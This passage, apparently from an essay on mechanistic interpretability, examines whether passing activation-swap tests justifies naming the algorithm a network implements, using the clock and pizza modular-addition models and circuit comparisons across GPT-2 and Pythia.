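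Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models they built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

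The test doesn't require an explanation, but it does require a list of the components outside the circuit, and for the indirect object task that list came from the same earlier studies. In the four-neuron example, no linear transformation turns the code at 0° into the code at 45°, because the neurons switch on and off at different inputs. So if changing components outside the circuit never rotates the code, the test would probably treat two equivalent networks as different.

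### From passing the swaps to naming the algorithm

The inference from a passed test to an algorithm needs several premises:

1. *The model's answers change as the task's symmetries require.* This holds for any network that is always right, including both clocks and pizzas.
2. *When researchers change activations, the model responds as the proposed algorithm predicts.* This held for the coset explanation, even in a network where that explanation was wrong.
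3. *Every rival algorithm would have failed at least one of the tests.* Clock and pizza break this premise if the tests only look at answers. Matrices and cosets break it if the tests only look at traces. In the XOR networks it fails even with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.
4. *The tests cover how components work together as well as what each one carries.* This fails in the 45 permutation networks whose neurons had both of the reported properties but didn't combine as expected.
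5. *Any internal difference that researchers use to exclude a rival is a difference in the algorithm.* The four-neuron codes break this premise.
6. Therefore, the model implements the proposed algorithm and not one of its rivals.

One reply is that the conclusion is too demanding. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that the directions it finds can still be used to predict and change a model's behavior.

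The reply is convincing for the four-neuron codes, since no symmetric task depends on which one a network uses. It is less convincing for clock and pizza. Either explanation predicts every answer of an intact network, but anyone planning to remove some of the network's circles would need to know which algorithm it uses. With only three circles left, the ordinary transformer that Zhong and colleagues identified as a clock still got every sum right, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers.
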